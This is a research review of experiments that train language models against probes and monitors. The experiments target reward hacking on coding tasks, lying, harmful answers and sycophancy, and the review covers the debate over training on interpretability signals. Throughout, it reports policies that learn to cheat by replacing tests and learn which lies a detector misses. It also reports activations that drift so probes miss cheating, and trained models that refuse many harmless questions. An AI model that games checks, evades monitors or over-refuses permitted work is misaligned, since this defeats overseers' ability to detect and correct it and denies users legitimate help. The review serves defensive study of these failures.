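In the experiments, too, light penalties and monitors with low recall did nothing to stop cheating. The policy could keep cheating without evading the monitors because the penalties did not outweigh the reward from cheating. The researchers measured how large the monitor's penalties were relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. The larger this ratio, the fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65). But a larger ratio also tended to come with stronger drift (a correlation of −0.24 between the ratio and the change in score).

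The heaviest setting combined double weight with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, so almost every answer lost some reward. The average penalty was close to the whole reward for correct code. In 40% of these runs, the policy collapsed, making no attempt to solve the problems and returning only wrong answers. When nearly every answer in a group is penalized, an answer that avoids the penalty scores above the group's average even if it is useless, and GRPO makes such answers more likely. Drift averaged −0.62 in the runs that collapsed against a probe. Collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of the paper's 670 runs, and two of those had a different cause.

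*RLVP* (2026) found the same problem with penalties checked by a program instead of a probe. When every attempt at a task fails, the penalty is often all that distinguishes one attempt from another, and the easiest way to avoid it is to do nothing. Training on the penalty alone reduced success to zero with every seed. The paper recommends keeping the reward for completing the task as the main signal and using the penalty only to influence how the policy completes it.

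Heavy monitoring can also make a probe worse at detecting cheating, even when the policy never cheats. In one coding run, Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of the answers at the start. The policy never cheated, so all these flags were false alarms. By step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing, and drift had reached −0.2. The researchers then used the trained policy's activations to score a fixed set of cheating answers from other runs, and found that the probe's recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the policy had learned to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half of the cheating, and the developer would have seen no sign of this in the policy's outputs.

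### Discarding flagged answers

Developers can leave a flagged answer out of the update instead of penalizing it. For example, a model might give four answers to one problem. Two cheat and receive a reward of 3.5 each, but the probe flags only one of them. The other two fail without cheating and receive 0.5 each.

| Answer | Score with a penalty | Distance from average | Score with discarding | Distance from average |
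| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheat, flagged | 0.5 | −0.75 | None | None |
| Cheat, missed | 3.5 | +2.25 | 3.5 | +2.0 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

With a penalty, the update makes the flagged cheat less likely and the missed one more likely, so the policy learns which answers the probe catches. With discarding, the flagged cheat has no effect on the policy, except that the KL penalty still applied to it in the experiments. The missed cheat is reinforced almost as much either way, so discarding reduces how often the policy is rewarded for cheating but can't remove the incentive to cheat.

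In the coding runs, discarding eliminated drift, but some policies still learned to cheat by exploiting the probe's existing errors. Discarding did not help with the text judge.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to discard every answer that counted as reward hacking, four of ten runs learned to cheat. An answer counted only if it successfully replaced the tests and its code was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but had correct code stayed in the training data, as did failed attempts to replace them. The policy kept learning to replace tests from these answers, and no penalty discouraged it. Developers who discard answers therefore need a low threshold or a broad definition of reward hacking, so that they also remove attempts and near misses.

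### Easier problems

Making the problems easier reduced cheating with or without a monitor. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of 992 coding problems, of which the untrained model could solve 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. On the easiest set, cheating began about 70 steps later, and policies that cheated kept somewhat more of their ability to solve problems. The researchers doubled the length of training on the easiest set to check whether cheating was only delayed, and the results hardly changed.

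GRPO's comparison of answers within a group may explain this. Suppose one of 16 answers cheats and earns 3.5. If the other 15 fail and earn 0.5, the cheat is 2.8 points above the group's average. If eight of the others are correct, it is only 1.3 points above, so the update favors it less and favors each honest solution just as much. A higher solve rate also helps when there is a monitor. Under the simulated 90% monitor, cheating and honesty earn the same at a solve rate of 20%, but honesty earns about twice as much at 49%. This remedy is limited because developers often want to train on problems that the model can't yet solve.

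### Mixed results outside code

In the medical environment, the policy earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician's reference answer and half a point if it agrees with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggests. In the biography environment, the policy learns to pad its text with invented facts. Wong and colleagues first applied their standard monitors. They then lowered the thresholds, used easier training examples, discarded answers the probe flagged instead of penalizing them, and replaced the text judge with a stronger one.

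| Environment and monitor | Effect of the standard monitor on cheating | Effect after the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice, probe | None | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical advice, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | None | Down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | None | Down 86.2 points |

On medical advice, both improved monitors reduced flattery to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe did so even though it was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.65 on the policy's answers. Lowering its threshold raised its recall from 18% to 75% and its false positive rate from 10% to 48%. The developer would therefore discard almost half the good answers, but performance would fall by only 1.2 points. The researchers chose this threshold using labelled examples from the environment, so a developer without such examples might not find it. They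 suggest choosing the threshold by the share of answers flagged during the first 15 to 20 steps instead.

The biography probe detected 68% of the padded texts in a labelled set but only about 30% of those the policy wrote as it learned to cheat. This is probably because the policy's inventions differed from those in the labelled set and training favored the ones the probe missed. Drift is an unlikely cause, because discarding answers eliminated it in the coding runs. Discarding answers and using easier biographies made the biography probe slightly less effective.

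The judge improved greatly on biographies, but fixing the reward still worked better than monitoring its effects. With the improved judge, the policy stopped padding, and 32% of its claims checked out, compared with 23% before training and 11% in unmonitored training. A policy trained with a reward that did not overvalue detail reached 49%.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) always applied their detector to the original model's activations, so drift in the policy's own activations could not change the score of a given response.

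The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with some background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer denies it. The researchers trained a logistic probe on 5% of the data and used it to help simulated labelers detect lies. An undetected lie is worth 2 points to these labelers, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so they prefer a lie to the truth unless they detect it. The researchers trained a reward model on the labelers' choices, then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the reward model's scores.

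If the detector's recall is R, a lie is worth on average

−1 × R + 2 × (1 − R) = 2 − 3R

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for the truth only if the detector's recall, R, is below one third. A policy that could not tell which lies would go undetected should therefore be honest with any detector that catches more than a third of them. Yet with recall below about 70%, the GRPO policies lied in more than 85% of their answers, because they had learned which lies the detector missed. With the deception probe on code, cheating raised the expected reward even without such knowledge, so the results on lying are much clearer evidence that a policy can exploit a probe's errors.

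Training with a high-recall detector, which caught 95% of lies, reduced deceptive answers to 8%, from 22% for the original Llama model. Cundy and Gleave explain that when the detector misses few lies, the reward model has too few examples to learn what the missed lies have in common. When they gave the reward model more informative labels, the detector needed higher recall to stop policies from lying. Developers may therefore need detectors with higher recall as reward models improve.

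The KL penalty also mattered. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, policies trained with a penalty weight below 0.05 lied undetected in about 90% of answers, and this rate fell toward zero as the weight increased. When the detector caught around 90% of lies, the weight made much less difference. The penalty can only help if the reference model is honest. Wong and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which left their coding policy a lot of freedom to move away from the reference model, though the weights in the two experiments aren't directly comparable because the reward scales differ.

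Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall, and the strength of the KL penalty hardly affected this rate. Under GRPO, the policy generates several answers to each question and is trained toward those that score well, so it can learn lies that earn high scores. DPO uses only one pair of answers per question, written in advance. However, methods that let the policy explore usually improve it more.

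In the main experiment, an expert reviews every flagged answer, so an honest answer never loses points because of a false alarm. Most developers who use a probe as a reward would skip this review. A preliminary experiment skipped it and gave every flagged answer −1, which would avoid 48,600 expert checks in a typical case. The results were similar to those of the main experiment up to a recall of about 90%. Above that, lying increased again, perhaps because the reward model learned more about how the detector worked from the many false alarms. Lowering the threshold to raise recall can therefore increase lying when nobody checks the flags.

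The deceptive policies also remained partly detectable. After training with a detector that caught 57% of lies, almost all of one policy's answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also caused more false alarms.

### Whether a penalty causes drift

Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary penalty in the reward is enough to make a model's activations drift. In the coding runs, the probe's score entered training only as part of the reward, with no gradient through the probe, and the activations still drifted. Wong and colleagues describe this as contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), which they cite for drift when the probe's score is part of the loss function, so that training can adjust the activations directly. According to their summary, Taufeeque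 and colleagues found that training with either penalties or gradients through the probe could produce honest policies or policies that evade the monitor, so both teams agree that honesty is possible.

There is a good theoretical reason to doubt that penalizing a probe's score causes activations to drift, because an ordinary penalty lacks the part of the gradient that would directly reward drift. Activations also change during training for other reasons. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training.

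But this kind of general change doesn't fit the coding results well. The policies that learned to cheat while flagged answers were being discarded showed no drift, so learning to cheat was not enough to cause it. Where drift did occur, it lowered scores mainly at the penalized layer. An indirect effect of the penalty could explain both findings. To make a flagged answer less likely, the update has to change the activations that lead to it, and the probe reads some of those activations. Similar answers would then score lower even though training didn't directly reward the change in activations.

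Differences in design may explain the rest of the disagreement. Wong and colleagues say that earlier setups, including that of Taufeeque and colleagues, used prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to get the model to cheat, whereas their model discovered how to cheat during training. Their weak KL penalty may also have let the activations move further. Testing both kinds of penalty in the same environment, at several KL weights, would show which difference matters.

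In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) made a small comparison of two ways to train a model with a probe. They used Gemma-3-1B, a model with one billion weights that had not yet been trained to avoid toxic language. In the first experiment, they used direct preference optimization (DPO). The original model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the replies that the probe scored as least and most toxic became the preferred and rejected answers. Because this scoring was finished before training began, later changes in the model's hidden states could not affect the scores. In the second experiment, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments while including the probe's score in the loss, with gradients flowing through the probe into the model.

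| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of the probe used in training | AUROC of held-out probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.87 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitation, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
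| Imitation, penalties from ten probes | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of the replies were toxic. DPO reduced this share, and the probe it used stayed accurate. In the imitation experiment, the probe penalty hardly reduced toxicity, and the probe lost a little accuracy. This pattern would be expected if gradients through a probe encourage drift, but the evidence is weak. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers call the results noisy. They also measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so a three-point difference is only three replies.

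Wehner and Fritz were surprised that probes stayed more accurate after DPO with a probe than after DPO with a text classifier. They suggest that training on the probe-based pairs tends to preserve the features the probe uses. This is hard to accept as it stands, because in both cases the model is trained only on which text was preferred, not on the score. The probe may have selected pairs that differ more clearly in those features, or the result may be chance.

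Their AUROC figures may also understate the drift, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the answers and doesn't change if every score falls by the same amount. Wehner and Fritz believe something like this happened in the imitation experiment, where the penalty lowered the scores but left toxic replies ranked above harmless ones. A monitor that kept its old threshold would then miss toxic replies it used to catch, even with an AUROC of 0.94.

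## Checking after training whether the readout still works

A policy trained against a probe usually ends up with a lower probe score, whether or not its behavior has improved. Running the original model over the new answers shows whether the trained policy's activations have drifted, but not whether the policy still represents the property in a form another detector could find. If the policy still does, developers can fit a new probe and continue monitoring.

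Fel and colleagues propose five checks, in which less and less of the original probe stays fixed.

| Check | What success shows | What failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original probe, unchanged | The old detector still works on the tested texts | Developers can't rely on the old detector, but the layer may still contain the property |
| A new linear probe at the same layer | The property is still linearly readable; if the original probe failed, its encoding has changed | The property has left the layer or survives only in a nonlinear form |
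| A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | If the new linear probe failed, the property survives in a nonlinear form | The property has probably left the layer, although a stronger probe might still find it |
| A new probe at another layer | The model still represents the property elsewhere | The tested layers show no sign of it |
| A separate model that reads the text | The text itself contains evidence of the property | The text contains no evidence that this model can detect |

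The first four checks need labelled texts that were not used to fit the probes. Researchers feed the same texts through the model before and after training, so that any change in the result comes from the model. They should also test a model trained for just as long without the penalty, because ordinary training changes activations too.

The separate model is a useful backup, but its success gives no information about the trained policy's hidden states. If the other checks succeed, the policy encodes the property but may not use it.

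### Moved, erased or hidden in a product

The effect of training on a property depends partly on what the training penalised. Fel and colleagues distinguish expression, which is how much of a property appears in a model's outputs or activations, from reliance, which is how much the model's decisions depend on the property. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without relying on it, in which case changing only the gender would not change the score. A model that refuses a harmful request relies on recognising the harm but expresses no harm in its answer.

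In the experiment with waterbirds and landbirds described earlier, the researchers penalised a vision network for relying on the background. When they kept the penalty on one fixed direction, the network learned to encode the background along another.

A two-layer linear model shows why. An encoder W turns the inputs x into a hidden state, a projection P deletes the direction that holds the unwanted property u, and weights w turn what remains into a prediction ŷ = wᵀPWx. With a squared-error loss, training changes the column of W that encodes u at the rate

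dWᵤ/dt = −(Pw) · E[(ŷ − y) u] = β · Pw

where y is the correct output and β is how much u contributed to the best prediction. The last step assumes that u has variance 1 and is independent of the other inputs, and that the projection has just deleted it completely and left the rest of the prediction intact.

The rate doesn't depend on how well the model currently encodes u, so rebuilding starts immediately. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a vector Pw of length 1, the first step restores 1% of the lost contribution. The new encoding also lies along the direction from which the model reads its useful features, so deleting it again can damage those features. If the task doesn't reward the property, β is zero and this pressure to rebuild the encoding disappears.

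A new linear probe can find a property that has moved in this way, but not one that the model has stopped encoding. Some of the reliance penalties multiply how strongly the output depends on a direction by how far the hidden state lies along it. Training can lower such a penalty by shrinking either factor, so the network may stop encoding the background instead of merely ignoring it. After training with one of these penalties on the last layer of the vision network DINOv2, the AUROC of new linear and nonlinear probes for the background fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and that of the original direction fell to near chance. The nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one, so the network had probably lost some of the information.

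The remaining possibility is a property that survives only in combination with another feature. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. In cheating answers the second number equals the first, and in honest answers it has the opposite sign. The possible states are

cheating: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)

honest: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

If long and short answers are equally common, both groups have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. A linear probe with weights p and q gives cheating answers a score of p + q or −(p + q), and honest ones p − q or −(p − q). Both sets of scores are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. The groups differ in covariance, which is 1 for cheating answers and −1 for honest ones, so a quadratic probe that multiplies the two numbers separates the groups perfectly.

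The next layer of a network can do the same with two simple units. If a and b are the two numbers,

max(a + b, 0) + max(−a − b, 0)

equals 2 for cheating and 0 for honesty. The property is then linearly readable again, one layer after a linear probe would have missed it.

Fel and colleagues found this pattern when they applied LEACE, which edits activations to remove a property's linear signal, to a middle layer of DINOv2. At that layer, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 for detecting the background and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Both linear detectors recovered within two layers.

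They also tested how often developers can safely update the deleted direction, using a single run of a small simulated network. When they updated it every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between updates. When they updated it at least every ten steps, a linear probe recovered almost nothing (R² of at most 0.014, where 1 is perfect), but a nonlinear probe recovered the property almost perfectly (0.99). The network was still using the property, since its accuracy after a fresh deletion was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806. In a second version with five runs, the nonlinear code also appeared with updates every 20 steps, after several hundred steps. The risk that the network develops a code the linear probe misses therefore depends on the length of training as well as the update interval.

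This supports a worry a commenter raised in response to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 post by Neel Nanda. The commenter expected that training against a frozen probe would usually leave something for a new probe to find, but that retraining the probe every 100 steps or so might produce models that are hard to probe at all. The experiments on language models test this worry more directly.

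### Countdown, with a forbidden file

Yeung and Ramaswamy's policy learned to imitate correct solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle. Fel and colleagues got much better results on a different version, in which the probe penalised a specific kind of cheating and a program still checked the answers.

During training with GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B reads the starting numbers from a file and submits expressions until one reaches the target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. Another file contains the target itself, but the prompt forbids opening it. A correct solution earns 1 point on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and more than 0.8 on any later attempt, while failure earns nothing.

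The researchers read the hidden states at layer 19 and took the highest probe score in each run through the puzzle. They standardised these scores within a group of 32 runs and subtracted 0.4 times the result from the reward, so a run two standard deviations above the average lost 0.8 points. The penalty fell to zero if every run in the group earned the same reward. Otherwise, when no run solved the task, only the penalties would differ, and the policy could learn to do nothing.

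Without a penalty, the policy opened the forbidden file in about 15% of runs at first and in every run after ten updates. A penalty on a random direction made no difference. Training only on runs that did not open the file worked with just one of three random seeds, which fits Wong and colleagues' mixed results from discarding cheating answers. The probe penalties nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten updates, and by the end the policies solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file.

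The penalties had the same effect on behavior whether the researchers sent gradients through the score, detached it or used a frozen reader. With gradients through the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, but it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other two methods. A new linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case.

Some of the drop to 0.57 could come from a general shift in the scores, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. A new threshold would correct such a shift without a new probe. But the probe direction also changed. The cosine similarity between the new and original directions was 0.53 with gradients through the score and 0.65 to 0.75 with the other methods.

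In these tests, the trained policies processed runs written by the original model. The results show that the trained policies still represent this kind of cheating, but not that the probes would catch a new kind. Wong and colleagues' biography probe, for instance, missed most of the padded texts that the policy wrote as it learned to cheat.

The researchers then gave the trained policies, with no training on chess, 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. All the policies trained with a probe penalty opened the file in at most 0.4% of puzzles. They solved 48% to 60% honestly when the probe had read the live policy's states, and 71% when it had read a frozen model's.

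The policies learned more than just to avoid opening the file. If the original model had never opened it, and had kept the solve rate it had when it left the file closed, it would have solved only about 37% of the puzzles. The policies' gain beyond that might come from practice at using files and submitting answers. Both exploits involve opening a file that holds the solution, so the result shows little about transfer to other kinds of cheating.

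It is also unclear why the frozen reader did best on chess. The paper describes it both as a frozen copy of the base model and as Qwen3.6-35B, a different and larger model, so the gain could come from freezing the reader or from using a better one.

Countdown may be an unusually favorable test. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so a policy that learns this can earn full marks without cheating. The commenter on Nanda's post argued that when a good alternative exists, a penalty only has to make evading the probe less attractive than switching to that alternative. On problems that the model can't solve honestly, training with the same penalty would create much stronger pressure to evade the probe.

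### Harmful answers

In the harmfulness experiments, the training signal came from a probe or a direction, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. The policy received no reward for completing a task.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probe scored their activations, and the score was backpropagated to update the model. The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much harmful help an answer gives.

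With the probes frozen, the probe penalty fell to zero but harmfulness stayed above 0.40. Training had moved the models' activations across the probe's boundary, and the models kept answering. Updating the probes after every step reduced harmfulness much further, and a linear probe fitted from scratch still detected it with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90.

A probe penalises bad answers without specifying what a good answer is, so the models' answers were not always what a developer would want. At the selected checkpoints, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" can mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text.

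Fel and colleagues used the same models and data but treated the score as a reward, without backpropagating through it. In their main version, a frozen copy of the original model read each answer, and the score came from the difference of means between harmful and safe answers. For each method, the table shows the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95% of the original performance on general tests and answered at least 80% of a set of harmless questions. The harmless questions in the table are a separate set, not used to select checkpoints.

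| Model and training | Harmfulness | Harmless questions answered | Original probe's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, updated probe with gradients | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from a frozen direction | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, updated probe with gradients | 0.19 | 86% | 0.52 |
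| Llama, reward from a frozen direction | 0.01 | 81% | 0.85 |

Training with the frozen direction nearly eliminated harmful answers, and the original probe still worked afterward. But the trained Mistral did not answer a third of the unseen harmless questions, up from about a tenth before training. The paper understates this increase by calling it "a few more refusals".

The comparisons in the table change several things at once, so the researchers ran further tests to find out what had damaged the original probe. When they trained with gradients through the score, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether they kept the training probe fixed or refitted it. When they used the same probe as an ordinary reward, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They also took a method that had preserved the original probe and added a gradient through that probe.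 Its AUROC was then 0.67 instead of 0.82 for Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 for Llama.

Together with the Countdown results, this is good evidence that gradients through the score cause most of the damage. Freezing the reader mattered less, since a direction read from the live policy without gradients preserved the original probe as well as a frozen one did. An ordinary penalty can still cause some drift, as it did in Wong and colleagues' coding runs, and AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount.

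The checks also show why researchers shouldn't judge a probe by how far the difference of means has turned. With the frozen reader, it turned by about 50 degrees in the trained Mistral, but the original probe still worked. A probe can keep separating two groups after the difference between their means has turned, as long as each group stays on its side of the probe's boundary.

In a longer run with gradients through the score, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral fell to 0.30 after 400 updates, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without a harm penalty. The commenter had feared that frequent updates would hide the property from linear probes, but this did not happen in this run, even though the probe was updated after every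 step. Longer training or larger models could still produce a nonlinear code like the one in the simulated network.

A working probe did not guarantee useful answers. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, the models trained with a frozen reader still had harmfulness scores of 0.01, and the original probe's AUROC was about 0.85. But they responded to harmful requests with long moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases, and of the harmless questions used for selection, Mistral answered only 40% and Llama 58%. The frozen reader kept drift from affecting the reward, but the policies could still exploit the reward through the text they wrote.

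The experiment also did not compare the frozen reader with a text classifier that supplies the reward through the same reinforcement learning algorithm. This comparison is important because a frozen reader's score, like a text classifier's, depends only on the text. The researchers instead used a text judge to choose examples for two other training methods. Those methods reduced harmfulness less, but the difference could come from the algorithm, so it is uncertain how much the hidden states contributed.

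### Sycophancy that no single example shows

For Countdown and harmfulness, a detector can recognise the relevant outputs one at a time. Sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open language model, requires a different approach because the training data contains hardly any of it. Blank and colleagues had found that the model became much more sycophantic during DPO. The test involves asking the model a factual question, telling it that its answer is wrong and measuring how often it changes the answer.

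Fel and colleagues had a language model check the training pairs for sycophancy. It flagged fewer than 1% of them, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than preferred. Using a sycophancy probe to remove 30,000 pairs lowered the trained model's sycophancy only slightly. Reducing the reward for individual answers with high probe scores didn't help much either.

The model probably learned from the contrast between two sources. Most of the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. Training a third model to prefer one source over the other may teach it the general differences between them, including one that almost no individual answer shows. If so, no detector that scores the answers separately could find the cause.

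The researchers therefore penalised the model's reliance on the sycophancy direction while it learned from the same pairs. Let s be the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one. With z as the hidden state and v as a sycophancy direction of length 1, the penalty is

λ · E[((∇s · v)(z · v))²]

where ∇s · v is how much the margin changes when the hidden state moves along v, and λ sets the strength. If the hidden state lies 3 units along the direction and each unit adds 0.2 to the margin, the squared term is (0.2 × 3)² = 0.36. If the margin doesn't depend on the direction, the term is zero, even for a very sycophantic text. An expression penalty would charge for the 3 units themselves.

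This kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO while the model gained nearly all the usual improvement on six benchmarks. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights. For the same reduction in sycophancy, filtering the data, changing the rewards and changing the prompts each lost about as much of DPO's benefit as training with a lower learning rate.

Penalising reliance is not a general solution, because two other ways of measuring it failed, one that replaced the hidden state's value along the direction with another example's and one that added noise to that value. The method also requires someone to suspect sycophancy beforehand and find a direction for it. The researchers chose theirs by testing whether adding or subtracting it changed the model's behavior. Doing so could move the rate of changed answers anywhere between 0% and 90%, whereas a random direction lowered the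 rate only to 43%. But the training texts that scored highest on the chosen direction looked much like those that scored highest on a random one.

During one training run, the original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe stayed at 1. The small decline is more informative than the probe's perfect score, although it comes from only 96 pairs of replies. The test replies came from ten templates, five that give in (such as "I stand corrected") and five that don't (such as "No, my original answer is correct"). A probe could therefore separate them by their wording, and almost any working language model represents that difference.

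### Commercial interest and outside evidence

Fel and colleagues work for Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that developers can train on internal signals safely. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* launched an interface for editing a model's features, though the company had deprecated it by February 2026. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview, two Goodfire employees describe the company's way into the market as making edits that remove problems such as reward hacking and sycophancy. Fel and colleagues report damaged probes, excessive refusals and degenerate text, and their code is public. But their harmfulness results come from one run per setting, and they chose the tasks and comparisons themselves.

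I know of no independent replication of the Countdown, frozen-reader or sycophancy results. The best outside support is for the narrower claim that a new linear probe usually works after training. Wehner and Fritz found that retrained toxicity probes consistently recovered high accuracy, even when the original probes had become less reliable. The team in Zurich and Tübingen found the same for harmfulness and dishonesty. Training Qwen3-14B against deception probes raised its honesty score on MASK from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and new linear probes still had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99. The honesty gain is harder to interpret because MASK has difficulty distinguishing lies from role-play, but this doesn't affect the results for the new probes, which were tested on other data.

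The two teams also agree that frozen probes fail when gradients flow through them. When Fel and colleagues trained models this way, harmfulness stopped falling at 0.53 to 0.62 with a frozen probe and reached 0.05 to 0.07 with a continuously updated one. But the models that reached those lower levels answered only 36% to 52% of the harmless questions used for selection.

The sycophancy experiment should be the easiest for outsiders to repeat, because Ai2, which developed OLMo, publishes the preference pairs, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. A repeat could use replies the models wrote themselves instead of templates, which would be a much harder test of whether a new probe still detects sycophancy.

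## Deciding whether to train on internal signals

Researchers who train a small model on a probe's score can usually check afterwards what the training did, because they chose a behavior with known labels. Developers of the most capable models may want to train against behaviors that nobody can label reliably. If the training teaches the model to hide the behavior, it also removes the evidence that would have shown this. Some people conclude that developers should never train on a model's internal signals.

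### A test that nobody trains on

In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques, which are methods for working out what happens inside a model, "The Most Forbidden Technique". Suppose a model produces an output [X] by some method [M], and people use a technique [T] to study [M]. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Mowshowitz's rule: "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." Mowshowitz's reason is that people use [T] to detect misbehavior. Training on [T] teaches the model to defeat it, so people lose that ability where they need it most. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2022, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

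This leaves open why training on outputs should be safer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 survey of the arguments, reproduces Bronson Schoen's answer. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and then the hidden states that produce it, but one who trains on the hidden states has no earlier stage left to check. If the bad behavior then seems to disappear, the model may just have learned to represent it in a way the detector misses.

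The survey also reports an example by Matt MacDermott that puts numbers on the difference between testing with a detector and training on it. Suppose 10% of the training methods a developer might try produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, the share of aligned models among those that pass is

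0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer trains on the test instead, and models learn to pass it without becoming aligned, the share of aligned models stays at 10%. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to fool, which the other side disputes. Discarding models is also expensive, because only 18% pass and the developer has to train between five and six, on average, to get one that does.

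### The case for using internals

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on the coding experiments with Wong and Engels, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He calls the ban "an isolated demand for rigor". Since all training optimizes a proxy, he sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on behavior but forbid those based on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as training a model not to do the right thing only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda wants to find out whether frontier developers should use these methods, and doesn't claim that they should.

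He also doubts that the test his critics want to protect is worth much yet. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he considers the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) experimental.

A commenter on his post pointed out that an ordinary reward model is close to a probe on a network's last layer, so developers have used something similar for years, apparently without serious harm to interpretability. But a reward model resembles the frozen reader, so this precedent provides little evidence about rewards computed from the hidden states of a changing policy.

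In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, makes a more ambitious proposal called "intentional design", which means choosing what a model learns from each training example. In his example, a model trained on many maths texts written in the voice of a pirate gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To predict this, researchers compute the gradient at the model's hidden states and measure how far it lies along each direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They weight the result by how active that direction is and average over the text. The labels on the highest-scoring directions describe what the text would teach.

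Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this by "not fighting backprop", though the essay doesn't explain them in detail. A commenter on *Goodfire and training on interpretability* replied that choosing among the parts of a gradient helps only if people can interpret all of them, because otherwise "the selection pressure just goes into the parts that you don't know about".

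McGrath complains that developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust something and start again. One of his critics, in a thread on *themanxloiner's shortform*, a forum user's page of short posts, called this loop one of the best assurances that nobody is optimising the internals to look good.

McGrath accepts much of the worry about testing. In the same thread, he wrote that he would endorse such methods for a frontier model only "if we were able to find a strong solution to the train/test issue". He favors training with tools that take little compute and testing with tools that take more, since a developer needs only one thorough test before release. The testing tools could include activation oracles, which are models that answer questions in words about another model's hidden states. Goodfire's essay describes all such solutions as hypothetical and in need of extensive testing.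 But McGrath would not promise to refuse leading developers as customers, partly because he might want to sell them monitoring tools. Goodfire would therefore decide for itself what counts as a strong solution.

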